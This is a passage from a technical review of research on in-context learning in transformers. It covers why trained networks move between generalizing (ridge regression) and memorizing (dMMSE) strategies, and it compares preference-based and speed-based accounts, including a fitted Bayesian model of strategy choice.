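A 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 characters first learned to use the examples. Its accuracy on the randomly labeled prompts later fell again, while its accuracy on the memorization test slowly rose and its training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had missed the decline in earlier work because they stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak. The new runs lasted up to 50 million. The researchers then varied the set-up:

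| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More images of each character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster fading |
| Wider vectors | Higher peak, slower fading |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Later peak, slower fading |
| Some characters far more common than others | In-context learning never appeared |
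| Moderate penalty on the size of the weights | No fading within the runs |

Only the weight penalty removed the fading. Penalizing only the feedforward blocks or only the image encoder reduced it, while penalizing only the attention layers did not. This fits earlier evidence that feedforward blocks store memorized information.

It is less obvious why the network abandons copying, which already solves the task. Singh and colleagues conjectured that attention never focuses entirely on the matching examples, so copying always leaves a little loss that memorized labels can remove.

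### From ridge regression to dMMSE

It is easier to see in regression why a network leaves the generalizing strategy, because dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge regression for any finite list of tasks. Panwar and colleagues observed the fading in this setting and called it forgetting. Their network trained on 256 tasks matched ridge regression at every prompt length at one point in training, but ended between ridge regression and dMMSE. Networks trained on eight tasks or fewer never generalized, and those trained on 4,096 or more kept generalizing through the end of training.

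In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed two-layer transformers through training. Some networks trained on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and others on an endless supply of new ones. Each list contained all the shorter lists, so every network had trained on the same first task. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the network's predictions on 512 sequences from that task, 8,192 numbers in all. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the predictions from all networks and checkpoints together.

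The second direction lined up with the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression, although neither predictor had entered the calculation. The first two directions covered only 27.5% of the variation, so the resulting picture of training leaves out a good deal. Within it, the networks took different paths:

- With the shortest lists, they went straight to dMMSE.
- With 16 to 128 tasks, they first bent towards ridge regression and then turned to dMMSE. The detour grew with the number of tasks.
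- With 182 or 256 tasks, they ended between the two.
- With 362 or more, they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

### A trade between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain these paths with singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian inference for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can give the same predictions. In this theory, the inference is over the network's weights given the pretraining data, whereas the Bayes predictors infer a task from a prompt.

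Consider a solution, meaning a setting of the weights that is a local minimum of the loss, together with the weights around it. After $n$ training samples, the negative logarithm of this region's posterior probability is approximately

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n ,$$

plus a constant that is the same for every solution. The posterior favors the solution with the smallest value. Here $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of how many effective parameters the solution uses. A parameter that needs a precise value adds one half to $\lambda$, and one that can vary freely without affecting the loss adds nothing. In a model with two parameters, a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ gives $\lambda = 1$, while a loss of $w_1^2$ gives $\lambda = 1/2$ because $w_2$ doesn't matter.

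Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, complexity matters most early on and loss matters most later. Suppose ridge regression has a coefficient of 50, dMMSE has a coefficient of 150, and dMMSE's loss is lower by 0.1. The posterior favors ridge regression until $0.1\,n = 100 \log n$, at about 9,100 samples, and favors dMMSE after that. If the difference in loss is 0.01, the switch comes at about 117,000 samples.

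A longer list of tasks should shrink the difference in loss and raise the coefficient of dMMSE, because the network has more to store. This gives three cases. With few tasks, dMMSE is simpler and more accurate, so the network learns it directly. With an intermediate number, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so the network learns it first and then switches to dMMSE. With many tasks, the switch would come only after training ends.

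To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient of each fully trained network by taking small random steps around its weights and measuring how much the loss rose. Among the networks that ended at dMMSE, the coefficient grew with the number of tasks and passed ridge regression's at about the number where the detour began. But it leveled off above 32 tasks, which may mean that those networks only approximated dMMSE. With long lists, no network ended at dMMSE, so they could not measure its coefficient for the third case.

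The theory also predicts that ridge regression is eventually replaced for every finite list of tasks. The networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of this. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a declining ability to change late in training as possible reasons, but leave the question open. They also acknowledge that gradient training is not Bayesian inference over weights, so the formula is a guide to the order of events and doesn't predict their timing.

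*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also attributes the order to a tradeoff between loss and complexity. It reproduces the fading in regression, classification, and a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn.

### A race between two strategies

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) explain the same observations by how quickly a network learns each strategy. Their task resembles the one with handwritten characters. A fixed list contains $K$ random vectors, each labeled +1 or −1. A prompt shows $N$ labeled vectors from the list and then repeats one of them without its label.

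They trained a transformer with one attention layer and a feedforward network, and analyzed a simplified version in which the two parts work separately. The feedforward network memorizes labels, attention copies them from the prompt, and the prediction adds the two results. Two numbers describe the attention part: $\beta$, how sharply it focuses on the matching vector, and $w$, how strongly it copies the label. Early in training they change according to

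$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\big), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta} .$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the feedforward network still gives to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls towards zero as memorization proceeds, while $c_2$ stays between 0 and 1. Because $c_1$ is a factor in both equations, memorization slows the learning of in-context copying and can stop it.

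The outcome then depends on whether attention or the feedforward network finishes first. The time attention needs is proportional to $N$ and very sensitive to the initial value of $\beta$. In separate experiments, the time the feedforward network needed to memorize the list grew like $K^{0.7}$. Equating the two times gives a threshold for $K$ proportional to $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer, close to the 1.43 they predicted from a much simpler model.

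The feedforward network could memorize lists well beyond this threshold, so capacity didn't set it. Near the threshold, about 250 runs with different random initial weights split into two groups, one that learned to copy fairly early and one that never did.

In the simplified model, copying fades only if training also penalizes the size of $w$; otherwise $w$ keeps growing. Once copying works, little error remains to drive memorization, so memorization slows greatly but continues. With the penalty, copying lasts only while it reduces the loss by more than the penalty adds to it. When the feedforward network has memorized enough labels, $w$ shrinks back to zero. Their transformer lost the ability when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feedforward weights.

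This agrees with the 2023 finding that penalizing the feedforward blocks reduces fading. But in-context learning also faded without any penalty in those experiments, so the race and the penalty can't fully explain the fading.

### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, asked why a network would learn a strategy that it later abandons. They again trained on handwritten characters, using a two-layer transformer without feedforward blocks and prompts with only two labeled images before the query.

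A hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network recalled the label it had memorized for the query's character, but it could use that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, next to either image. To find out which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network that copies from the matching image gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the memorized label. The answers shifted from the swapped label to the memorized one during training.

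The two strategies turned out to use nearly the same second layer, and only the first layer changed between them. Two experiments showed that this sharing helps in-context learning to appear:

1. The researchers trained a new network on prompts with randomly assigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve. It made little progress. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning the hybrid, it learned quickly.
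2. They repeated this with second layers from a network trained only on prompts that the hybrid can solve. Layers from the middle of that run, after about 10 to 32 million sequences, still helped. Earlier and later ones didn't.

In-context learning is thus easier to learn when the hybrid is also available, although the hybrid eventually displaces it. A small mathematical model captures both effects. Its loss is

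$$(L_1 + \mu)\,L_2 + \alpha\,\|a\|^2\|d\|^2 .$$

$L_1$ is the error of the in-context strategy, which depends on the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$. $L_2$ is the error of the hybrid, which depends on $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer, and the last term discourages the model from keeping both $a$ and $d$. The vector $d$ is eight times as long as $a$, which makes the hybrid slower to learn.

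Suppose the model has learned the in-context strategy perfectly, so that $L_1 = 0$. The first term is then $\mu L_2$. If $\mu$ is positive, training can still reduce the loss by learning the hybrid, and $a$ eventually shrinks to zero. If $\mu = 0$, the loss is already at its minimum and the in-context strategy stays.

Under the model, making copying as accurate as memorizing should prevent the fading. Singh and colleagues did this by putting the query image itself among the examples, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

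### Generalization as an early stage of memorization

In some models, one process produces both generalization and memorization. A simple example is Bai and Huang's linear attention model, whose loss is quadratic and includes a weight penalty. The loss therefore has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. The speed of learning in each direction affects the path to that minimum but not the final weights.

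The test loss of this model either rises or falls steadily during training, depending on the number of prompts, whereas transient generalization requires it to fall first and then rise. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that linear attention can't show it at all, because it can't express the memorizing predictor. They study the same regression task with kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features of the whole prompt. For the kernels they consider, this method learns simple polynomials in the prompt's numbers before complicated ones as the amount of training data grows. It goes through three stages:

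1. It predicts with the average of the training tasks, whatever the examples are.
2. It learns a polynomial of degree three, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x$, where $x$ is the new input.
3. It learns polynomials of higher degree, which pull its predictions towards the training tasks.

If the training tasks average to zero, the prediction at the second stage is one step of gradient descent from zero, which is also what the best single linear attention layer computes. This prediction works for new tasks because it depends only on the average and covariance of the training tasks, and a finite list of tasks can have the same average and covariance as the Gaussian it was drawn from. The higher-degree terms depend on features such as skewness, which is zero for a Gaussian but almost never for a finite list. In this account, a network that generalizes has not finished learning the memorizing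 predictor.

The match with ridge regression is only approximate. With eight dimensions and 16 examples, the second stage recovers an average of 64% of a new task's weights when the training tasks average to zero.

Turnbull and Simon then tested whether the idea applies to transformers. They trained 12-layer networks on lists of 256 tasks. The lists differed mainly in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. With ordinary random lists, the networks generalized and then memorized. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual size delayed memorization. When they removed it entirely, the network still generalized at the end of training. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the outcome depends on how Gaussian the tasks are, not on how many there are. The experiment shows that the number of tasks isn't decisive by itself, but in ordinary experiments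 longer random lists are also closer to Gaussian.

### Telling preference from speed

The explanations of Carroll and colleagues and of Nguyen and Reddy represent two general accounts. In a preference account, the network ends with the strategy that the training data favor, given its loss and complexity. In a speed account, it ends with the strategy it learned first, because that strategy removes the error that would have driven the other. They make different predictions for several experiments:

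| Experiment | Preference account | Speed account |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs with different initial weights, near the threshold | Similar outcomes | Two distinct groups |
| Slowing the learning of one strategy | Same final strategy | The threshold moves |
| Starting some runs from each strategy | All end with the same one | Each keeps its own |
| Training much longer | The favored strategy takes over | The first strategy stays |

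Measuring the local learning coefficient is less decisive, since a simpler solution may also be quicker to learn.

The third experiment favors the preference explanation. In the 2025 work of Singh and colleagues, networks ended with the hybrid whether they learned in-context copying first or had already learned the hybrid when they first saw the normal prompts. The fourth had mixed results, because some networks abandon generalization and others have kept it through the longest training runs so far.

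*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides the most direct evidence on the first two. It trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a fixed list of $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. Below about 94 chains, the networks memorized the chains and never learned the best general strategy, which is to estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt. At 94 chains, some of the 64 runs learned this strategy early and the others never did.

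The researchers then slowed the learning of the general strategy by shrinking some of the gradients, without changing the architecture or the data. The threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. A pure preference account doesn't predict the first result, because shrinking the gradients changed neither the loss nor the complexity of any solution.

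Above this threshold, the general strategy appeared first and was later replaced by memorization, as a preference account predicts. The time before memorization took over grew with the number of chains $K$ as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, so it would be about 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. The formula implies that the network never memorizes above about 7,000 chains, which the researchers attribute to limited capacity. That limit is an extrapolation, and a second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorized, was about 5,000.

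A network that still generalizes at the end of training may therefore be beyond its capacity limit, or it may not have trained long enough to memorize. Training it longer can reveal that it needed more time, but can never confirm that it is beyond the limit. Measuring how long generalization takes to fade for several shorter task lists gives a better indication, because it shows whether that time grows steadily with the number of tasks or diverges at a finite number.

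## A fitted Bayesian model of which strategy a network uses

Whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on both the number of training tasks and the length of training, so a theory that predicts which it does should cover every combination of the two. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues proposed such a theory and fitted it to trained transformers. Each strategy is a Bayes predictor that infers the task from the prompt, and the theory treats pretraining as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use.

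They wanted to know why a network would ever learn a generalizing strategy when a memorizing one has a lower training loss.

### Three settings with the same pair of predictors

In each setting, the network trains on a fixed list of $D$ tasks drawn from a wider distribution. $M$ now stands for the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only those $D$ tasks, and $G$ for the generalizing predictor, whose prior is the wider distribution.

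The simplest setting is balls and urns. A task is an urn with a fixed mix of ball types, the prompt is a series of balls drawn from it with replacement, and the network predicts the next ball. The researchers choose the urns at random, with every possible mix equally likely. $G$ adds one to the count of each ball type in the prompt, then divides by the new total to get probabilities. $M$ averages the mixes in the training urns, weighting each urn by the probability that it would produce the balls in the prompt.

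Suppose there are two colors, and the training list has two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. The prompt is red, red, red, blue. $G$ predicts red with probability $(3+1)/(4+2) = 0.67$. The prompt is 16 times as probable under the first urn as under the second, so $M$ gives the first urn a weight of 0.94 and predicts red with probability 0.76.

The second setting is linear regression, where $M$ is dMMSE and $G$ is ridge regression. The third is Nguyen and Reddy's task of labeling a vector that has already appeared in the prompt, except that the prompt contains noisy copies of the listed vectors. $M$ compares the unlabeled vector with all $D$ stored vectors and ignores the examples. $G$ compares it with the vectors in the prompt and copies the labels of the closest ones.

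Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers with 64-dimensional vectors for 100,000 steps, using 11 task lists that ranged in length from 4 to 4,096 tasks. The checkpoints from the 11 runs form a map with the number of tasks on one axis and the number of training steps on the other. They made 72 such maps by varying the prompt length, the task dimension and the width of the feedforward blocks.

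### Measuring where a network lies between two predictors

To place each checkpoint between $M$ and $G$, they used a relative distance,

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the network and $d$ is a distance between two sets of predictions. For regression, $d$ is based on squared differences, and in the other settings it is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The result is 0 for a network that copies $G$ and 1 for one that copies $M$. If the network is 0.3 from $G$ and 0.1 from $M$, and $G$ and $M$ are 0.4 apart, the result is 0.75.

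All three settings gave similar maps. With training time fixed, longer lists moved the network from $M$ to $G$, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. With a list of intermediate length, further training moved it from $G$ to $M$, an effect called transient generalization. The network was close to one of the two predictors on most of the map.

The relative distance doesn't distinguish a network that blends the two predictors from one that switches between them. It is also 0.5 for any network that is equally far from both, even if it resembles neither. So the maps are only useful where the network's outputs lie near the line between the two predictors. Early in training they don't lie near it, because a network may begin by predicting the average task whatever the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore applied their theory only after a blend of $M$ and $G$ fitted the network's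 outputs well, using a cut-off they chose by rule of thumb.

### Pretraining as inference about strategies

The theory applies Anderson's rational analysis to pretraining. It predicts that the network's output is a weighted average,

$$h(\text{prompt}) = p_M\, M(\text{prompt}) + (1 - p_M)\, G(\text{prompt}),$$

where $p_M$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing strategy given the pretraining data. Bayes' rule gives the odds of $M$ against $G$ as the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data, multiplied by the ratio of their prior probabilities. In logarithms,

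$$\eta = \log\frac{p_M}{1-p_M} = \log\frac{P(\text{data}\mid M)}{P(\text{data}\mid G)} + \log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)} .$$

The loss is a negative log-probability, so the data term is a sum of loss differences. Let $\Delta L(D)$ be the average loss of $G$ on the training tasks minus that of $M$. A perfect Bayesian learner would have evidence of $N\,\Delta L(D)$ in favor of $M$ after $N$ training steps.

Neural networks learn from data much less efficiently than that, and the first assumption describes how. After $n$ steps a network's loss is about $L(\infty) + A/n^{\alpha}$, a power law that researchers have found in many kinds of training. Summing the part above $L(\infty)$ over $N$ steps gives a quantity proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues divide this by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one step, and treat the result as an effective number of samples,

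$$N_{\text{eff}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha} .$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence. This step of the derivation is loose because $\gamma$ is a single constant, while the divisor is a predictor's average loss, which differs between $M$ and $G$ and changes with the number of tasks.

The second assumption is that training prefers simple solutions. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(Q)$ of a predictor $Q$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The theory gives $Q$ a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$, where the exponent $\beta$ allows for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. Together the assumptions give

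$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}, \qquad \Delta K(D)^{\beta} = \ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

In $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$, the exponent applies to each complexity before the subtraction. The weight on the memorizing strategy is $p_M = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

To illustrate with made-up values, suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\Delta L = 0.02$, and the complexity term is 10. Then $\eta = 0.02\sqrt{N} - 10$.

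| Training steps | Evidence for memorizing | $\eta$ | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 160,000 | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 250,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 360,000 | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 640,000 | 16 | 6 | 0.998 |

The network generalizes at first because the prior favors the simpler strategy, and it switches at 250,000 steps, when the evidence outweighs the prior. Doubling the complexity term to 20 moves the switch to 1,000,000 steps, and so does halving $\Delta L$. Doing both moves it to 4,000,000 steps. A longer list of tasks increases the complexity term and reduces $\Delta L$, so the time to the switch can grow faster than the list does.

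Carroll and colleagues expected the same two effects in regression. In this formula, unlike theirs, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of samples and the complexity penalty stays fixed during training.

### Estimating complexity with file compression

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated an upper limit on it for each predictor. They wrote the predictor as a short Python program, removed comments and spare whitespace, and added any stored numbers it needs. For $M$ in the urn setting, these include the full table of training urns. They then compressed the result with four standard programs and used the smallest file size as the estimate. The estimate grows with the number of tasks for $M$ but stays the same for $G$.

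The exponent $\beta$ has a large effect because file sizes are much larger than the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the compressed sizes are 100,000 bits for $M$ and 4,000 bits for $G$. With $\beta = 1$, the prior odds against $M$ would be $2^{96{,}000}$ to one. With $\beta = 0.2$, the sizes raised to the power $\beta$ are 10 and 5.25, the complexity term is 3.3, and the odds are about 27 to one.

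Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three unknowns, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, separately for each map by minimizing the difference between the predicted blend of $M$ and $G$ and the transformer's outputs. They used 80% of the points on each map for fitting and the other 20% for testing. Park and colleagues had earlier fitted a separate set of weights for every combination of tasks and steps, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

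### How well three parameters fit

The table gives the average agreement between the theory and the transformers over the maps for each setting.

| Setting | Match with the transformer's outputs | Correlation of $p_M$ with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

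The match with the outputs partly reflects how similar $M$ and $G$ are. On a long prompt from a training task, both predictors come close to the right answer, so any blend of them would do well. The correlations in the last column are more specific to the formula, but they are not independent evidence for it, because the relative distance is close to the blending weight that best fits the network's outputs, and the three parameters are fitted to those same outputs. Still, it is impressive that three parameters reproduce the boundary across a whole map, including the points left out of the fit. Those points come from the same maps, so they test interpolation more than extrapolation.

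Removing any of the three parameters makes the fit worse. If the evidence grows in proportion to $N$ ($\alpha = 0$), the Bayesian model predicts memorization far too early, at step 500 in the illustration above. Without $\beta$, the penalty on complexity is far too large.

Widening the feedforward blocks made the networks memorize more, which moved the boundary towards longer lists. Raventós and colleagues also found that the threshold rose with width in their small networks. The fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width, so in the theory, wider networks penalize complexity less. But the theory doesn't predict the effect of width, because $\beta$ was refitted at each width. The fits show that changing this one number can account for the effect.

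### Predictions beyond the fit

Wurgaft and colleagues drew three further predictions from the formula and tested them mainly on balls and urns.

The first concerns how the relative distance changes during training. For a fixed list, it should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. The measured curves had this shape, and even for long lists they kept rising slowly towards $M$.

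That led to a direct dispute with Raventós and colleagues, who had found that beyond the threshold more training data moves a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim false. On regression with 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster toward dMMSE. The two observations are compatible, and Raventós and colleagues were right about the distance they measured. For example, if $G$ is at 0 and $M$ is at 1 on a line, a network might move from position 0.1 along the line and 0.5 away from it to position 0.2 along the line and 0.1 away. Its squared distance to $G$ falls from 0.26 to 0.05 and its squared distance to $M$ from 1.06 to 0.65, while the relative distance rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

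The new experiment is also a weak test of their threshold. Lists of 256 and 512 tasks are far below the threshold they found even in a small network, so both groups would expect memorization to dominate there, although the two set-ups differ in noise and prompt length.

The second prediction is that behavior changes fastest near the boundary where $\eta = 0$. The measurements agreed, but the researchers computed the rate of change from S-shaped curves they had fitted to the data, and such curves are always steepest around their middle.

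The prediction about timing is the boldest. Setting $\eta = 0$ and solving for $N$ gives the step at which memorization takes over,

$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

This time should grow faster than the number of tasks. To check this, they trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, with a learning rate that shrank during training. The measured times grew faster than the number of tasks and mostly matched the formula. The last two deviated from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than expected.

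For any finite list, $\Delta L$ is above zero, so $N^*$ is finite, though it may be large. The formula therefore implies that every network would eventually memorize. It doesn't include a capacity limit like the one that the experiments in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* suggested for networks trained on Markov chains.

### Where the model falls short

The theory allows only two strategies, but Markov chains need at least four, because a network can either memorize the chains or estimate from the prompt, and it can use either state frequencies or transition frequencies. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the best of the four on training sequences is memorizing the chains and using transition frequencies. Among the other three, memorizing with state frequencies is better when there are few chains, while estimating transitions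 from the prompt is better when there are many. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the extension to be straightforward. Each strategy would get its own score from loss and complexity, though more scores would mean more chances for error.

A deeper problem arises with prompts from new tasks, because the fits use mainly prompts from the training tasks and the weight $p_M$ is the same for every prompt. Full Bayesian inference would keep updating the weight with each example in the prompt. In the two-urn example with equal weights on $M$ and $G$, a prompt of ten red and ten blue balls from a new urn is about 23 times as probable under $G$ as under $M$, so Bayes' rule would cut the weight on $M$ from 0.5 to 0.04. The fitted model leaves it at 0.5. Wakayama and Suzuki's mixture predictor does update the weights of its task families with every example. Prompts from new tasks would show whether a network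 near the boundary does so too.

The complexity measure is crude because it ignores that some operations are easy for a transformer and others are hard. This caused a visible error in the classification task with 16-dimensional vectors. Networks trained on short lists behaved almost exactly like $M$, as if memorizing a few vectors were much simpler than copying a label from the prompt. The formula missed this difference because the compressed programs for $M$ and $G$ were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of $G$'s program by five on those three maps, which they present as an after-the-fact correction. The fit improved, though the theory still gave $M$ too little weight for some short lists.

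The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which affected the results. With a constant rate, some networks stopped partway to $M$, although the theory predicts that the weight on $M$ should approach 1. Shrinking the rate during training brought them closer to the predicted path. The researchers loosely compare this to slow cooling in older optimization methods. But in regression the effect appeared with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises, and disappeared with 5,000, and in longer runs the networks leveled off again.

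The model also gives the two strategies the same effective number of samples. That makes it a preference account, so it can't explain why the threshold for Markov chains moved when researchers slowed the learning of the general strategy. Turnbull and Simon's kernel regression first generalizes and then memorizes without comparing two predictors.

### Next-token training as data compression

The preference for simplicity is an assumption in this theory. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) try to derive such a preference from the training objective. Their argument starts with prequential coding, a way of compressing data. A sender and a receiver agree on a learning method. After each item, both update the same model, and the sender encodes the next item using the model's current probabilities. An item with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

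For the prompt red, red, red, blue, the add-one rule gives the four balls probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5. Their product is 0.05, so the code length is 4.32 bits. The memorizing predictor with two urns gives the whole prompt a probability of 0.054, so its code length is 4.20 bits.

The sum of these code lengths is the usual next-token loss. Training a network to predict the next token over many prompts therefore makes it a learning method with a short average code length. A method that needs many examples before it predicts well has a high loss early in the sequence, so training favors methods that find simple rules quickly. The network's fixed weights define the learning method, and its internal vectors hold the model it forms from a given prompt.

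Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by changing the objective. One network learned to predict the label of a new input, as usual. The other learned to predict the label of an input already in the prompt, which rewards only fitting the examples. Both had to compress the examples into a short vector so that the second network could not simply look up the answer. The first network had lower error on short prompts in linear regression, in fitting sums of sine waves and in the code-breaking game Mastermind, but the two were equal on long prompts. When the networks fitted noisy cubic curves, the second used higher powers than the true curve contained.

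They also tested the importance of short prompts directly by training networks on sequences from hidden Markov models, with the loss computed only on the second half of each sequence. These networks did worse on short prompts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant beyond 100 tokens. The theory describes what the training objective rewards, but a given architecture may not achieve it. On Mastermind with many examples, an ordinary network trained from scratch on the examples did better than in-context learning, and GPT-4o did worse than a baseline that used only how often each answer had occurred.

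Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work as support for the tradeoff between loss and complexity. But in the compression argument, the complexity is that of the rule a network infers from one prompt, while in the fitted model it is that of a whole strategy. The difference matters when the list of training tasks is finite, because the memorizing predictor then has the shortest average code on those tasks, so next-token loss alone would favor it.

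Explaining a preference for generalizing requires counting the length of the learning method's own description, including its list of stored tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues note that this length belongs in the total code length, but ordinary training doesn't penalize it. The fitted model's prior adds this penalty. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest instead that the networks of Raventós and colleagues may have lacked the capacity to store so many tasks, but they don't test this.

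Prequential coding might also improve the complexity estimates. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it to estimate the description length of a trained model. If encoding the labels takes 1,200 bits while the network learns, but would take only 900 with the final network, the model's estimated description length is the difference, 300 bits. Unlike the size of a Python program, this estimate depends on the architecture and the training method.

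### "Non-Bayesian" in relation to which prior?

Raventós and colleagues put the phrase "non-Bayesian in-context learning" in their title, while Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given constraints. The two groups mostly agree on the facts but differ in what they count as the prior.

| Meaning of "Bayesian" | Few training tasks | Many training tasks |
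|---|---|---|
| Bayes predictor under the training-task prior | Good match | Poor match |
| Bayes predictor under the true-task prior | Poor match | Good match |
| Average of the two, weighted by loss and complexity | Good match | Good match, with three fitted parameters |

In the text, Raventós and colleagues describe the networks past the threshold as "non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution". With that qualifier, the label is correct and compatible with ridge regression being the Bayes predictor under the true-task prior.

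The other paper uses "Bayesian" to describe pretraining as well as the prompt. Its prior over strategies favors simple ones, so it can be rational to use $G$ even though $M$ has the lower training loss. But "given constraints" is an important qualification, because a learner that uses its data inefficiently and whose complexity penalty has a fitted exponent is Bayesian in a looser sense than a network that matches the posterior mean. The label is least misleading when the prior is stated with it, as in "approximately Bayesian under the true-task prior".

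### Explanation or redescription

Psychologists have long disputed whether added constraints like these explain behavior or only redescribe it. Bowers and Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that theorists can change priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that Bayesian models become unfalsifiable. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics misjudge how researchers use the models and don't test the framework against specific alternatives. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) take this reply to mean that the models are statistical tools and that few researchers claim the mind really performs Bayesian computations.

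Elmoznino and colleagues make the same complaint about in-context learning, where nobody specifies the initial prior, so it could explain a failure as easily as a success.

This complaint applies less to the fitted model than to one whose prior is chosen freely. The two predictors follow from the list of tasks and the distribution behind it, with nothing to adjust. Apart from the factor of five, Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexities without looking at the networks. Three parameters then had to fit a whole map, and the formula could have failed on the held-out points or on the timing of memorization. It did fail in part, on the networks that leveled off, so it can't accommodate every result. The model is still a statistical tool in the sense of the psychologists' debate, because the researchers don't claim to know how training weighs the strategies or how the network combines them.

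The evidence is better for the lower level of the theory than for the upper one. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) drew new parameters for each training sequence, so the transformers had no list to memorize. They then calculated what the Bayes predictor would do in unfamiliar tests, without fitting any parameters to the networks. In one test, each token stood for a pair of states from two independent Markov chains, and they shuffled the token labels at test time. A predictor that still assumes the old pairing can never recover all the lost information. Its predicted extra loss was 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.309 after 1,024 tokens. In another test, they replaced the transition probabilities partway through a sequence. Replacing both chains should add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as replacing one, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350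 bits.

Those tests concern inference about the task under one known prior. No comparable test exists for the weights on strategies, since each map needed its own three parameters. One of these, the exponent $\alpha$, could be measured separately. It is supposed to be the rate at which the network's loss falls during training, which the learning curve shows, but Wurgaft and colleagues inferred it from the network's predictions. If the two values agreed, $\alpha$ would be a measured property of training. A stricter test would fit the parameters at a few network widths, extrapolate them to a new width, and predict that network's whole map before training it.

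## Evidence from inside trained networks

The fitted model predicts a network's outputs without using its weights, so it can't show how the network produces them. Circuit analysis tests the steps by which the network computes its outputs. A researcher works out which attention heads and feedforward blocks matter and what each one passes on, then alters one of these intermediate results and checks whether the output changes as it should if the proposed mechanism is right.

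Some regression experiments give partial evidence of what trained networks compute. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to recover $X^\top y$ from a network's vectors, and Raj and Reddy moved keys from one prompt to another. A fuller analysis exists for simpler prompts, in which each token is a state of a Markov chain.

### Four strategies for one prompt

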